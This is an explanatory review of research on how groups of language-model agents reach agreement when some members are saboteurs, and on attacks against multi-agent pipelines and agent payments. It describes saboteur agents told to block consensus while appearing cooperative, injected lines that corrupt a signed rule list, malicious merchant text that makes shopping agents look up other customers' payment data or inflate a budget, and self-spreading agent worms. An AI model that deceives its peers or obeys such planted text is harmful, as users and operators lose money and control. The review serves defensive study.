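The players were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two open models with about 8 and 14 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026.

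Ordinary software could get the agents to agree on some number with one line of code. No agent can send different proposals to different recipients, so all agents receive the same list of opening proposals, and a rule such as "take the smallest number on the list" gives them all the same answer after one round. But that number might be a saboteur's. With 51 possible answers, guaranteeing that an honest agent proposed the agreed number would take at least 52 agents, even with only one saboteur.

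### Honest groups often fail on their own

Without any saboteurs, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid consensus. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%, and both often ran out of time. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When it warned Qwen3-14B that saboteurs might be present, valid consensus fell from 75.4% to 59.1% and took about twice as long, although none of these runs included a saboteur. Berdoz and colleagues attribute this to merely mentioning saboteurs, but the printed prompt without the warning states that all agents are honest and adds "trust them!" The 16-point gap is therefore between a warning and a reassurance. Agents given neither might fall between the two results or outside that range.

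El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, found a similar effect in the stag hunt, a game in which four players each choose "stag" or "hare". If all four choose stag, each gets 10 points. A player who chooses hare always gets 3, and one who chooses stag when anybody else chooses hare gets nothing. Before choosing, every player broadcasts one word. All four chose stag in 5% of rounds when El Mir and colleagues told the players that each could see only its two neighbours' words, but in every round when they imposed the same restriction without telling them.

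Some of that difference comes from other changes to the prompt. The version without the warning also left out the number of players, and it raised cooperation from 70% to 100% even when everybody could see every message. Still, both experiments suggest that although it is sensible for operators to warn agents that their peers may be dishonest, the warning can keep a group of honest agents from getting anything done.

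### One to four saboteurs among eight honest agents

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four saboteurs to a group of eight honest agents running Qwen3-14B. The saboteurs had secret instructions to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. Even one made the success rate collapse. On their project page, they add that in many of the settings every run timed out. Invalid consensus stayed rare throughout.

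It might seem that the saboteurs blocked the game by refusing to vote for an end to it, but the stopping rule makes this impossible. With four saboteurs, the group has twelve members, and two-thirds of twelve is eight. The eight honest agents can therefore stop the game by themselves. The same holds for smaller numbers of saboteurs:

| Saboteurs | Agents in total | Votes needed to stop | Honest votes available | Honest votes needed if every saboteur votes to stop |
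|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

The number game is fairer than the stag hunt because honest agents that settle on one number and vote to stop will succeed whatever the saboteurs do. In the stag hunt, a player who announces "stag" and then chooses hare makes full cooperation impossible under the rules, so it is unsurprising that El Mir and colleagues saw full cooperation fall from 77% to zero. When a run of the number game timed out, at least one honest agent must have held a different number or declined to vote to stop. The saboteurs could cause this only through the numbers they proposed and the reasons they gave.

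With three or four saboteurs, the honest agents need all their votes to end the game, so one that hesitates can keep it going. The instructions gave them reason to hesitate, because one rule in the warned version requires all agents to propose the same number to win, while the winning condition further down requires this only of the honest ones. An agent that takes the first rule literally will wait for a saboteur that never agrees. Even an agent that understands the rules correctly doesn't know who the saboteurs are. If eight agents propose 23 and a ninth insists on 41, the ninth could be a saboteur or an honest agent that nobody has persuaded yet.

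The same caution explains why false agreement was rare. As the last column of the table shows, the game couldn't stop unless at least four honest agents voted to stop, and they had instructions to continue as long as honest agents seemed to disagree. So a disagreement led to another round, and eventually to a timeout.

The saboteurs also had little reason to try for a false agreement. Under their main instructions, a saboteur won if the game timed out and lost if it stopped with all honest agents on the same number, so one that talked everyone into adopting its own number would have lost. The instructions also included the advice that voting to continue was "usually best", which discouraged saboteurs from ending the game early while the honest agents still disagreed. For these reasons, and because no answer in this game was wrong, the low rate of invalid consensus is weak evidence that groups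 of language models resist being talked into a wrong answer.

The saboteurs destroyed liveness, the agents' ability to eventually reach a decision. In the expense example, B and its colleagues would never decide whether to pay the $100. That is better than paying a false claim, unless the attacker wants to stop the company from paying anyone.

Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two sizes of model from one family and one saboteur strategy. They also ran each saboteur setting only 25 times. With so few runs, an observed success rate of about 50% is compatible with a true rate between roughly 32% and 68%, so the experiment can show that the success rate collapses but not whether three saboteurs do more damage than two.

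A more skilled saboteur would probably do more harm. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sabotage agreement instead of just instructing it to. They first taught a small model to predict how honest agents respond to a given message, then let the saboteur practise against those predictions. In a similar number game with three honest agents, the trained saboteur cut the rate of agreement by more than two-thirds and did more damage than any of the simpler saboteurs they tested. Training the honest agents further on recorded attacks removed most of the effect.

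### Removing the extremes with ordinary code

If the trouble lies in how language models handle each other's proposals, taking part of that work away from them may help. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tried this with fifteen honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. Their game has no vote and runs for a fixed number of rounds. The group succeeds if all honest agents hold the same number at the end, no matter who first proposed it. Some saboteurs push for high numbers and others for low ones.

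In theory, a group can withstand f saboteurs if it has at least 3f + 1 members, so fifteen honest agents can withstand up to seven (15 + 7 = 3 × 7 + 1). But in one series of ten runs per setting, the agents agreed in 70% of runs without saboteurs and only 10% with two. With six saboteurs, they never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

Anand and Pappas then added a filter to each agent. Ordinary code sorts the proposals and removes the f highest and the f lowest before the model sees them. If the proposals are 2, 21, 22, 24 and 49, and f is 1, the model sees only 21, 22 and 24. With this filter, the groups agreed almost every time. Even without a saboteur, it raised agreement from 60% to 100% in ten runs with f set to 6. The models seem to have trouble with any wide spread of proposals, whether or not a saboteur causes it.

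The failures of the unfiltered groups are consistent with the theorem for 3f + 1 participants. The theorem guarantees that a working procedure exists, but prompting a model to move towards "the bulk of the other proposals" is not that procedure. The filter also kept working with more saboteurs than the theorem allows for. This is consistent with the theorem because its bound concerns the worst possible adversary, while these saboteurs pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas point out that a saboteur proposing numbers inside the honest agents' range could get past the filter.

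The filter removes the highest and lowest proposals, so it needs proposals that can be put in order. It would work for expense amounts or delivery dates, but not for seven written plans.

### When only some agents have to act together

Agreement is also easier to reach if not every agent has to agree. *IBGP* (Mao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) defines an "imperfect" Byzantine generals problem for tasks that need only k agents. Suppose one agent has to release a payment while another records it, so k is 2. If neither acts, there is no harm, but if only one does, the accounts will be wrong. The number of willing honest agents who act must therefore be either zero or at least k. If all honest agents are willing at the start, at least k of them must act.

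The protocol has to withstand up to f attackers, who may tell different agents different things:

1. A trusted source of randomness picks the number of rounds and keeps it secret until the last one.
2. Every agent announces whether it is willing to act.
3. In each round, a willing agent stays willing only if it counts at least k + f willing agents.
4. After the last round, an agent that is still willing acts if it counts at least k.

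The attackers can push individual agents above or below the threshold by sending "willing" to some and "unwilling" to others. To cause harm, they must bring the number of willing honest agents below k, but not to zero, exactly in the last round. If they do it earlier, the honest agents who are still willing can't reach a count of k + f even with every attacker's support, so they all withdraw safely. The attackers therefore get only one guess at which round is the last. If every length from 1 to 20 rounds is equally likely, the protocol is safe with a probability of at least 95%.

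The threshold requires k + f honest agents, or k + 2f agents in total. A task that needs two agents, in a group with four attackers, therefore requires ten, while full agreement without signatures would require thirteen. The threshold no longer requires fewer agents than full agreement when a task needs many agents relative to the number of attackers.

Mao and colleagues tested the protocol on agents trained to play simple games and parts of StarCraft, not on language models. The protocol scored between 96% and 100% for robustness in seven of eight settings, and 51.5% in the other. Mao and colleagues suggest that general AI agents could follow it through simple prompt instructions. Given Berdoz and colleagues' results, it looks safer to have code do the counting and ask the model only whether it is willing.

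### Questions that an agent can answer for itself

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports much more hopeful results, with groups of seven agents finding the right answer despite six faulty members, a fault rate of 85.7%. In its method, CP-WBFT, every agent answers a question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1. An agent then adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's score is higher than its own. The group picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and the number of supporters only breaks ties. One agent with a score of 0.95 can therefore outweigh six with a score of 0.9.

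Zheng and colleagues obtained the scores either by asking the model how confident it was or by using a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether its answer is right. With the self-reported scores, the groups answered 90% to 100% of school mathematics questions correctly, but only 20% to 40% of a set of questions about safe behaviour. With the probe, the groups answered every question correctly in every network layout.

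The faulty agents in these tests were weaker models doing their best, not liars. One test, for example, put GPT-3.5-turbo alongside an honest GPT-4o-mini. Zheng and colleagues chose ten questions for each task that strong models tended to answer correctly and weak ones didn't. Even so, the weak models did quite well in some tests. In the mathematics test with stated confidence, where every agent could talk to every other, 70% of the first answers were correct. Even if the honest agent was right every time, the six "faulty" ones must have been right about 65% of the time, so a simple majority vote would also have had a good chance of being right.

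The probe results are more impressive, because the group found the correct answer even though only one in seven first answers was correct. But whoever runs the probe needs access to every agent's internals, which a company can arrange for its own agents but is unlikely to get for a supplier's.

A real liar can easily exploit stated confidence. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), saboteurs sent a weaker model's answers with a claimed confidence of 1.0. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, one saboteur in a fully connected group of seven reduced the strong agents' accuracy under CP-WBFT from 78% to zero.

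Lee and colleagues propose a method in which the receiver does the scoring:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours, who score it with their own models and ignore anything the sender claims about its quality.
3. Each agent discards up to F of the answers it received, starting with the lowest score, but only those that it scores below its own. F is the number of unreliable neighbours it allows for.
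4. It revises its own answer in the light of the rest, and the group repeats the exchange for six rounds.

The network needs enough links for the agents to stay connected after discarding messages. With this method, the majority of the honest agents answered 77% to 83% of the AIME problems correctly, depending on the network.

Lee and colleagues also tested a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, on HMMT-25, a set of competition problems. With four honest agents and three saboteurs, the honest majority was right on 93.3% of the problems, compared with 10% under CP-WBFT. But the honest agents had solved all of the problems before they exchanged any messages, so the exchange made them slightly less accurate. Weaker agents benefit more from it. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the exchange raised their accuracy from about 43% to between 55% and 60%, and the stronger agents in the same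 groups also improved a little.

The classical bounds do not allow three saboteurs among seven agents, let alone six saboteurs. The bounds still hold, because their proofs concern honest participants who have only messages to go on. An agent given a mathematics problem can also work out the answer, or at least check someone else's, and reject a wrong one however many agents support it. The theorems also require success against every possible behaviour of the faulty agents, while these experiments measured how often a group succeeded against one or two kinds. The "faulty" weaker models in the tests by Zheng and colleagues would count as honest in the theorems.

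In the expense example, B can check whether the items on a receipt add up to $100, but not whether the manager approved the payment, however capable its model is. If B scored A's report for correctness, the score would mostly reflect how plausible the report sounded, and a false approval can sound just as plausible as a real one. For questions of this kind, the hopeful results offer little protection, and the number of faulty agents matters as much as it does in the theorems. Lee and colleagues describe how, even on questions that agents can check, an overconfident agent may give low marks to its neighbours' correct answers, discard them and stay wrong.

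### Newer models and lying peers

Newer models can probably play the number game better than those Berdoz and colleagues used. In *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), groups of GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5-Flash agents all reached consensus, after 9, 11 and 14 rounds respectively. However, that work focuses on reducing the resources used for communication, and it treats a group as having agreed once the remaining differences fall below a threshold.

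*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) tests the problem of a dishonest peer more directly. One agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, and knows the situation only from the reports of four scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the agent. Because the reports overlap, the lies eventually contradict the honest reports. When the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models fell to 62%. Authentication helps here because an agent can learn to distrust a particular scout only if it knows which reports came from that scout.

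A group needs more than better lie detection. Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each fact that pointed to the right one. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36%. To succeed, the agents had to let one member's unsupported report outweigh the apparent consensus, which is also what a lone saboteur would want. Anthropic concludes that making agents more sceptical or more trusting across the board would solve one problem, either sabotage or overlooked facts, by making the other worse.

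## Requirements corrupted before an agent signs them

The saboteurs in the number game had orders to disrupt it. An agent without such orders can do similar damage if text planted in its input misleads it into passing on a corrupted message under its own valid signature. When several agents share a job, one such message near the start can distort the work of the whole group. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this risk signatures remove.

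### From the user's request to a decision

Their test system consists of an orchestrator, two workers and a merger, all language models. Only the orchestrator reads the user's request, and it writes a brief for the others. Each worker proposes values for some of the settings the user wants decided, and the merger combines the proposals into a final decision. The brief travels through a relay, which may change it.

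One request concerns three on/off settings: administrator access, a security review and a vendor's VPN connection. It contains two binding rules. If administrator access is on, the review must be on, and if the review is on, the VPN must be off. The user would also like administrator access and the VPN on, where the rules allow. The request also includes irrelevant sentences and a withdrawn draft that looks like a rule. Turning on administrator access and the review but leaving the VPN off obeys both rules. An agent that never received the VPN rule has a reason to turn the VPN on, since that satisfies one more preference. Chen and colleagues built every task so that losing or changing one particular rule would give the agents a reason to break the original rule.

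The protected version of the system uses a signed list of requirements:

1. For each binding rule, the orchestrator copies the sentence from the request word for word and translates it into a formula, such as "review on implies VPN off".
2. Ordinary code discards any item whose quotation does not appear in the request or whose formula is malformed.
3. The code adds a task identifier and a one-time number, then signs the list with a key that no language model ever sees.
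4. On receipt, code checks the signature and rejects an altered list.
5. Code evaluates every formula on the merger's decision. If one fails, the merger gets a single chance to correct the decision, and if the new one also fails, the system refuses to act.

The actual runs used one shared secret key in place of the orchestrator's private key. Chen and colleagues later re-signed the stored lists with Ed25519, a standard signature scheme, and every check gave the same result as before.

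### What the signature adds and what the check adds

Chen and colleagues ran the system under five conditions. One had no attack, and in another the relay shortened the brief in good faith. The other three were attacks: the relay deliberately weakened or removed a rule, a worker received a false notice that the user had revised the rule, or the merger received a false notice that the rule was only advisory.

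A decision counted as unsafe if the system carried it out even though it broke one of the user's original rules. With Qwen3-8B, signing and checking cut unsafe decisions across the three attacks to 9.0%, from 69.4% with a structured list that nobody signs or checks. The table shows the effect of the signature separately from that of the code that checks the decision, with 48 tasks in each cell.

| Condition | Unsafe decisions: plain structured list | Unsigned list, decision checked | Signed list, decision checked |
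|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Relay shortens the brief | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Relay alters a rule | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0.0% |
| False notice to a worker | 64.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| False notice to the merger | 52.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Signing the list made a difference only when the relay altered a rule. Without a signature, the code checked the decision against the forged rule, and 79.2% of the runs ended in a violation. With a signature, no run with an altered list ended in a violation. In the other cases, signed and unsigned lists did equally well, so the benefit came from checking the decision.

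That check mainly stopped bad decisions and did not make good ones more common. Without an attack, the system reached a correct decision in 43.8% of runs whether the list was plain or signed, but with the signed list it refused to act in 39.6% of runs. When the relay altered a rule, the system never reached a correct decision. An attacker who controls the relay can therefore no longer cause a violation but can still stop the work.

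Two other open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, seldom broke rules unless the relay interfered. In 36 tasks without an attack, the plain list led to one and three unsafe decisions, respectively. The signed list led to four and six, because the code sometimes enforced a rule that the orchestrator had copied wrongly. The signed list also cut gpt-oss-20b's correct decisions from 97.2% to 63.9%, largely because the model often failed to produce a usable list. The signed list helped these models only against tampering in transit, where violations occurred in 83.3% and 100% of runs with the plain list and in none with the signed list.

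Chen and colleagues also had a language model look for violations in the decisions the code checked. Of 61 decisions by Qwen3-8B that broke a rule, the code caught 78.7% and the model caught 59.0%. A model checker can't replace a signature either, because it receives only the forged rule. With gpt-oss-20b, adding one to the plain list left violations under tampering at 83.3%.

When Chen and colleagues replaced Qwen3-8B's list with a correct one, unsafe decisions fell to zero under all five conditions. The remaining risk therefore came from how the orchestrator read the request. Even without an attacker, 54 of the 139 items it listed as binding were only preferences.

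### One hostile line before the signature

An attacker can exploit this weakness without touching the signature. Chen and colleagues added one line to the text that the orchestrator reads before it writes the list. The line said that the user had withdrawn or changed a rule, or told the orchestrator to leave it out. Unsafe decisions with the signed list rose in all three models:

| Model | No hostile line | One hostile line |
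|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

Each of the 76 unsafe decisions in the right-hand column came from a corrupted list with a valid signature. The key was safe, nobody changed the list after signing, and the code enforced it correctly. Checking quotations against the request didn't help, because the hostile line had become part of the text the orchestrator received. The check also couldn't catch a rule the orchestrator left out, since there was no quotation to check.

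Qwen3-8B had a lower figure even though the targeted rule was missing or wrong in 62.5% of its lists. The system refused to act in 41.7% of runs, mostly because the decision broke some other rule. In a small test with GPT-5.6-luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, unsafe decisions rose from one in twelve tasks to nine. Chen and colleagues did not test any lab's flagship model. They also used only three fixed wordings and didn't try to optimise them, so a determined attacker might do better against the models they did test.

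### Checking the list before signing it

Chen and colleagues propose eight further checks between writing the list and signing it. They implemented six in ordinary code and applied them to the recorded runs. Every item must quote the request, and the user's text must stay separate from text from other sources. A sentence counts as binding only if it contains a word such as "must" or "never". An exception must stay attached to the rule it modifies. Every binding sentence in the request must have a matching item in the list. If any check fails, the code does not sign the list.

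These checks blocked all 76 unsafe decisions. The search for missing rules flagged every one, while labelling the origin of the text did not change any outcome.

The code also refused to sign for 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. Those percentages overstate the loss, because only five of the 34 harmless requests refused would have ended correctly, four of them with Qwen3-8B. Another 16 would have ended in an unsafe decision because of the orchestrator's own mistakes, and 13 without any decision. Qwen3-8B's share of correct decisions fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, while gemma-4-12b's stayed the same.

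Perfect protection is unlikely to carry over to real requests. Chen and colleagues took some of the code's keywords from the wording of the attacks, and one program generated all the requests from the same sentence patterns. A real user might write "please keep the VPN off during reviews", which contains none of the words that mark a rule as binding. The code refuses to sign if the orchestrator lists that sentence and doesn't notice if the orchestrator omits it. One of the two untested proposals would avoid this problem by having the user or another approver confirm important items before the code signs the list.

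### Valid signatures on manipulated purchases

AP2 already has the user approve a mandate on a trusted screen. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early study of attacks on AP2, pointed out that correct cryptography does not make the information behind a mandate trustworthy. Two later analyses examined the consequences in more detail.

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) played a malicious merchant who controls the product descriptions that a shopping agent reads. When they put an instruction in a description to look up another customer's payment methods, the agent did so in 90% of trials. Instructions to alter the shopping cart, for example by adding an item or raising a price, worked in 56% of trials. They reached these rates by refining the wording over three rounds, after first attempts that succeeded in 32% and 14% of trials, respectively.

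Other descriptions tested contained no instruction, only a false claim by the merchant, such as that the cheaper of two suitable products had been discontinued and replaced by the more expensive one. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this led the agent to choose the more expensive product in 73.3% of trials. Strictly speaking, such an agent is honestly mistaken rather than compromised. The resulting cart contains a real product at its displayed price, so it passes every check in the protocol.

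Training models to ignore instructions in documents does little to protect them against false statements of fact. False claims worked in 23.3% to 73.3% of trials across seventeen Google models and in 41.1% with GPT-5.5. They worked in only 1.2% with Claude Opus 5, which often checked the claim with the merchant or suggested another product. Models can evidently learn to treat such claims as unverified, but AP2 can't control which model its users run.

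How the text reaches the assistant also matters. Google's consumer assistant rejected one such claim in all eight trials when a user pasted it into the chat. But when the assistant found the same sentence on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials.

AP2's designers consider prompt injection impossible to prevent and rely on constraints in the mandate to limit the damage. Louck and colleagues applied a list of permitted payees and a price ceiling to carts from successful attacks. These constraints stopped all 634 redirected payments and all 534 inflated prices, but missed all 597 added items because those left the total unchanged. AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present sets no constraints.

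Louck and colleagues therefore propose comparing each cart with a stored copy of the product listing and preventing the agent from choosing whose payment methods it looks up. These measures blocked the account lookups and the altered carts without false alarms, but they accepted all 68 carts that resulted from false product claims, because those carts matched the listing.

For such carts, the proposal requires the user to confirm any product that costs more than the cheapest suitable one, unless the user has set a budget. This rule flagged all 68 carts. It also flagged 16 of 24 legitimate purchases of more expensive products, the 16 for which the user had set no budget. The rule doesn't catch a dishonest merchant whose product is the cheapest suitable one, and it doesn't protect a user who confirms without reading.

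An attacker can also corrupt the budget. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them as high risks. They describe how a user might ask for a camera costing no more than $50 and end up paying $80:

1. The merchant's terms claim that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee.
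2. The shopping agent copies this into the draft mandate, which now has a ceiling of $80 and no restriction on who receives the money.
3. Another agent is supposed to report departures from the user's request, but a recent change to its prompt lets it accept those that the context seems to justify. It raises no alarm.
4. The signing screen describes the extra $30 as headroom, and the user signs.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera, and the shopping agent signs the purchase.

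All the signatures are valid, and the purchase satisfies the mandate. Aviv and colleagues would let the merchant's text report a fee but never raise a limit or remove a restriction, and ordinary code would enforce this. The signing screen would display the exact maximum, state when the mandate allows any payee, and reject a maximum above the user's own limit. For that last check, the screen needs to get the $50 limit directly from the user, because the shopping agent's version may already be corrupt.

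### How one compromised agent becomes several

A misled agent's output is another agent's input, so planted instructions can spread between agents. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that such an attack needs no access to the channels between agents. The compromised agent passes the instructions on in its normal messages, which carry its genuine signature. In one experiment Chu describes, a compromise spread exponentially from a single agent to more than a million others.

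Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, studied this kind of spread in three open-source systems for running agents. The agents keep notes, reread them at scheduled times and exchange messages in shared channels. One message from an ordinary account started a compromise that passed through a chain of three agents in each system, and through another chain that crossed from one system to another. Nobody had to do anything after the first message, and the agents used only permissions they already had. The schedule largely determined the speed, so agents that wake up every few minutes could spread a compromise much faster than those that wake up once a day.

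The researchers ran these controlled tests on their own agents. The two models that Zha and Wang compared, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time, but both are old by late 2026. The tests show that a compromise can spread unaided, but not how far it would spread among current models. Chu suggests mixing models from different families, since text that misleads one may not mislead another. That isn't guaranteed to work, since GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are from different families and had identical results.

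#### A moving value of f

Theorems about Byzantine agreement fix in advance f, the maximum number of faulty agents. They allow for a faulty agent that behaves correctly at first and misbehaves later, so their guarantees hold even when compromise spreads through a network of language models, as long as the number of compromised agents stays within f until the group has decided. Chu's conclusion that the guarantees do not apply to such networks is therefore too sweeping. However, it is difficult for an operator to choose an f that will still be large enough when the group decides.

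Suppose ten agents use a procedure that withstands three faults, the most that ten can tolerate without signatures. One agent is compromised at the start, and in every round each compromised agent misleads one more. After two rounds, four agents are compromised, which exceeds the limit, but the procedure can need four rounds to finish.

Adding agents helps much less than it would against independent failures. A hundred agents can tolerate 33 faults, but at the same rate of spread, 64 of them are compromised after six rounds. Having ten times as many agents gives the group four more rounds before faults exceed the limit, but it also raises the number of rounds the procedure may need from 4 to 34.

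One more faulty agent than a system is designed to tolerate can be enough to produce contradictory decisions. For example, four agents, A, B, C and D, might expect at most one fault and require three matching signed votes for a decision. If C and D are both compromised, they can sign "pay" with A and "reject" with B. Both decisions then have three valid signatures, even though A and B followed the rules.

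Inspecting the agents before a vote may not reveal how many are compromised. Chu gives the example of a support agent that saves a planted note while handling a routine request and acts on it six weeks later, when it deals with a refund. Until then, its behaviour looks normal.

#### Slowing the spread

Restricting permissions helps but makes agents less useful. In one of the systems that Zha and Wang tested, disabling messages stopped the compromise from spreading, although the first agent stayed compromised. Disabling file writing kept the compromise from persisting but still let it spread. Only disabling both prevented persistence and spread, and the agents could then no longer do their normal work.

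Zha and Wang's own defence uses software to track text that came from outside and to stop an agent from rereading saved outside text while it can take risky actions. If the agent has to read new outside text, the software then removes its ability to take those actions. Zha and Wang prove that a compromise cannot persist and spread if the software intercepts every such read and labels everything the agent derives from outside text. In one system, the defence blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated. They report that normal work continued, but give no measurements of how the defence affected it.

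The defence could restrict agents considerably, because sending a message to another agent counts as a risky action. In the expense example, A reads a receipt from an employee and then reports to B. If the defence were applied strictly, A couldn't send its report until a separate procedure had cleared it. To clear the report safely, that procedure would have to determine whether the receipt had misled A, and it couldn't determine this from A's signature.

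## How agents respond to signed false claims

The company loses money on the false report A signed about the $100 expense only if B asks the payment tool to pay and the tool does so. This is true however A came to sign the report, including through text planted in what it read. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, tested both steps in simulated tasks where an agent decides whether to request a protected action (one that needs authorisation, such as issuing a payment). They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick, but several experiments have usable results for only some of these models.

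### Delivering, authorising and acting

An agent can forward an approval without being entitled to give one. It can also request a payment that it has no right to approve. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe a group of agents by three separate relations:

- Communication: which agents can deliver messages to which others.
- Authorisation: which sets of signers can together authorise a given action.
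- Execution: which agents can ask a tool to carry out the action, and whether the tool checks their authorisation first.

Suppose a payment needs the manager's signature. A relay can deliver the manager's approval to B but can't create it. The manager may not have access to the payment tool. B does, but if the tool checks for approval, it will reject any request from B that lacks it.

The approval reaches the tool as a proof p, a set of signed statements. With S(p) for the distinct signers of p, the tool accepts the proof if

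bound(p) and fresh(p) and Q ⊆ S(p), for some accepted set of signers Q.

"Bound" means that the statements name the specific claim, action, object, version and scope, so nobody can use the approval of one expense to pay another. "Fresh" means that the proof is within its time limits. A proof that lasts until noon still passes at eleven, even if the manager who signed it at nine changed their mind at ten. Multiple signatures from the same signer count as one.

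Comparisons between whole systems can easily confuse these relations. When Zhu and colleagues kept the final message the same and changed only its route, none of 27 comparisons met their standard for a large effect, a difference of at least 10 percentage points that chance was unlikely to explain. When the relays could rewrite the message, the route affected some models' results. Between one pair of routes, the rate at which false claims led to a completed action differed by 33.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 16.7 for Claude. The difference was 6.7 points in the opposite direction for Llama and zero for Nemotron. The relays nearly always preserved the proofs, so the surrounding wording probably caused the differences.

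### The same claim in two worlds

Every task has two versions, one in which the official record shows that the manager approved the expense and one in which it shows no approval. The agent can't see the record and reads the same claim in both versions. It can request the payment, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing.

In an experiment with 24 such tasks, Zhu and colleagues compared unsigned claims with claims from an authenticated source with delegated authority to approve. Only Claude and Nemotron produced valid results. When the claim was false, the credentials made Claude choose the protected action 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points more often, and Nemotron 33.3 to 37.5 points more often. The increases were similar when the claim was true. The rates for true and false claims never differed by more than 4.2 points, or one task in 24.

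The models could hardly have done better at telling true claims from false ones, since nothing in the text distinguished them. The experiment measures how much weight an agent gives to credentials when it can't check the claim. Whether Claude and Nemotron gave them too much depends on how often authorised signers are right. If 999 of 1,000 such reports are true, B should pay more readily when it sees one. In these tasks half the claims were false, which is presumably far more than in a normal office. Still, the result gives a rough idea of how much a compromised approver would help an attacker. Across 24 false claims, credentials led to about eight to ten additional requests for the action. In each of those cases the agent could have asked for confirmation instead.

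### Does a verified name have the same effect?

The credentials in that experiment combined proof of who sent the message with a statement that the sender had authority to approve. The agents may have responded to either, so the increase can't be attributed to authentication alone. Zhu and colleagues ran another experiment on 60 different tasks, using labels that granted no authority. The table shows how often each model chose the protected action, first for false claims and then for true ones.

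| Label on the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 50.0% / 56.7% | 98.3% / 95.0% |
| Authoritative wording without support | 0% / 0% | 50.0% / 46.7% | 98.3% / 98.3% |
| Verified identity | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 98.3% / 98.3% |
| Outdated or out-of-scope source details | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 46.7% / 48.3% |
| Metadata that confers no authority | 0% / 0% | 83.3% / 83.3% | 95.0% / 98.3% |

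Llama acted on almost every unsigned claim, so verifying the sender's identity could hardly raise its rate. Claude never acted on a claim, signed or unsigned, though its rate had plenty of room to rise. In the earlier experiment, delegated authority shifted Claude's responses by a third or more, so Claude may respond to authority but not to identity. This comparison is loose because the tasks were different.

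Nemotron's results are harder to interpret. A verified identity lowered its rate from 50.0% to zero for false claims and from 56.7% to zero for true ones, so the model became more cautious but no better at telling them apart. The metadata label, which Zhu and colleagues included as a neutral comparison, raised Nemotron's rate to 83.3%. The model may simply be reacting to how the label looks. Small differences in the table mean little, because Nemotron's 50.0% and 56.7% without a label come from identical text.

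### Do agents trust a known peer too much?

Other researchers have also found that labels of origin influence models, though the size of the effect varies widely. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) added one statement to a prompt and labeled its source as trusted or untrusted. When the statement pointed to a wrong action, changing the label changed five models' actions in 5.4% of cases. Labeling the statement untrusted corrected 4.0% of decisions and turned 1.2% from right to wrong, so the models mostly used the label sensibly. The prompt also contained trusted evidence for the right action, whereas B has only A's word. That difference probably explains why credentials had so much more influence in the paired-worlds experiment.

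Credentials can make a model give up an answer it could have worked out for itself. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (*LLMs Trust Their Own*, 2026) showed twelve open models a question along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3% of cases when the peers had no label, 19.6% when they were labelled safety-aligned, and 6.2% when they were labelled not safety-aligned. Asking the models to reason step by step halved the rate for unlabelled peers, to 6.7%.

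In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined agents that assign work to others. A coordinating agent had four subagents, one of which had a risky goal, such as carrying out an instruction planted in a web page. When another subagent's response contradicted the risky response, the coordinator still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases on average, with rates from 48.0% to 100% across sixteen combinations of model and agent software.

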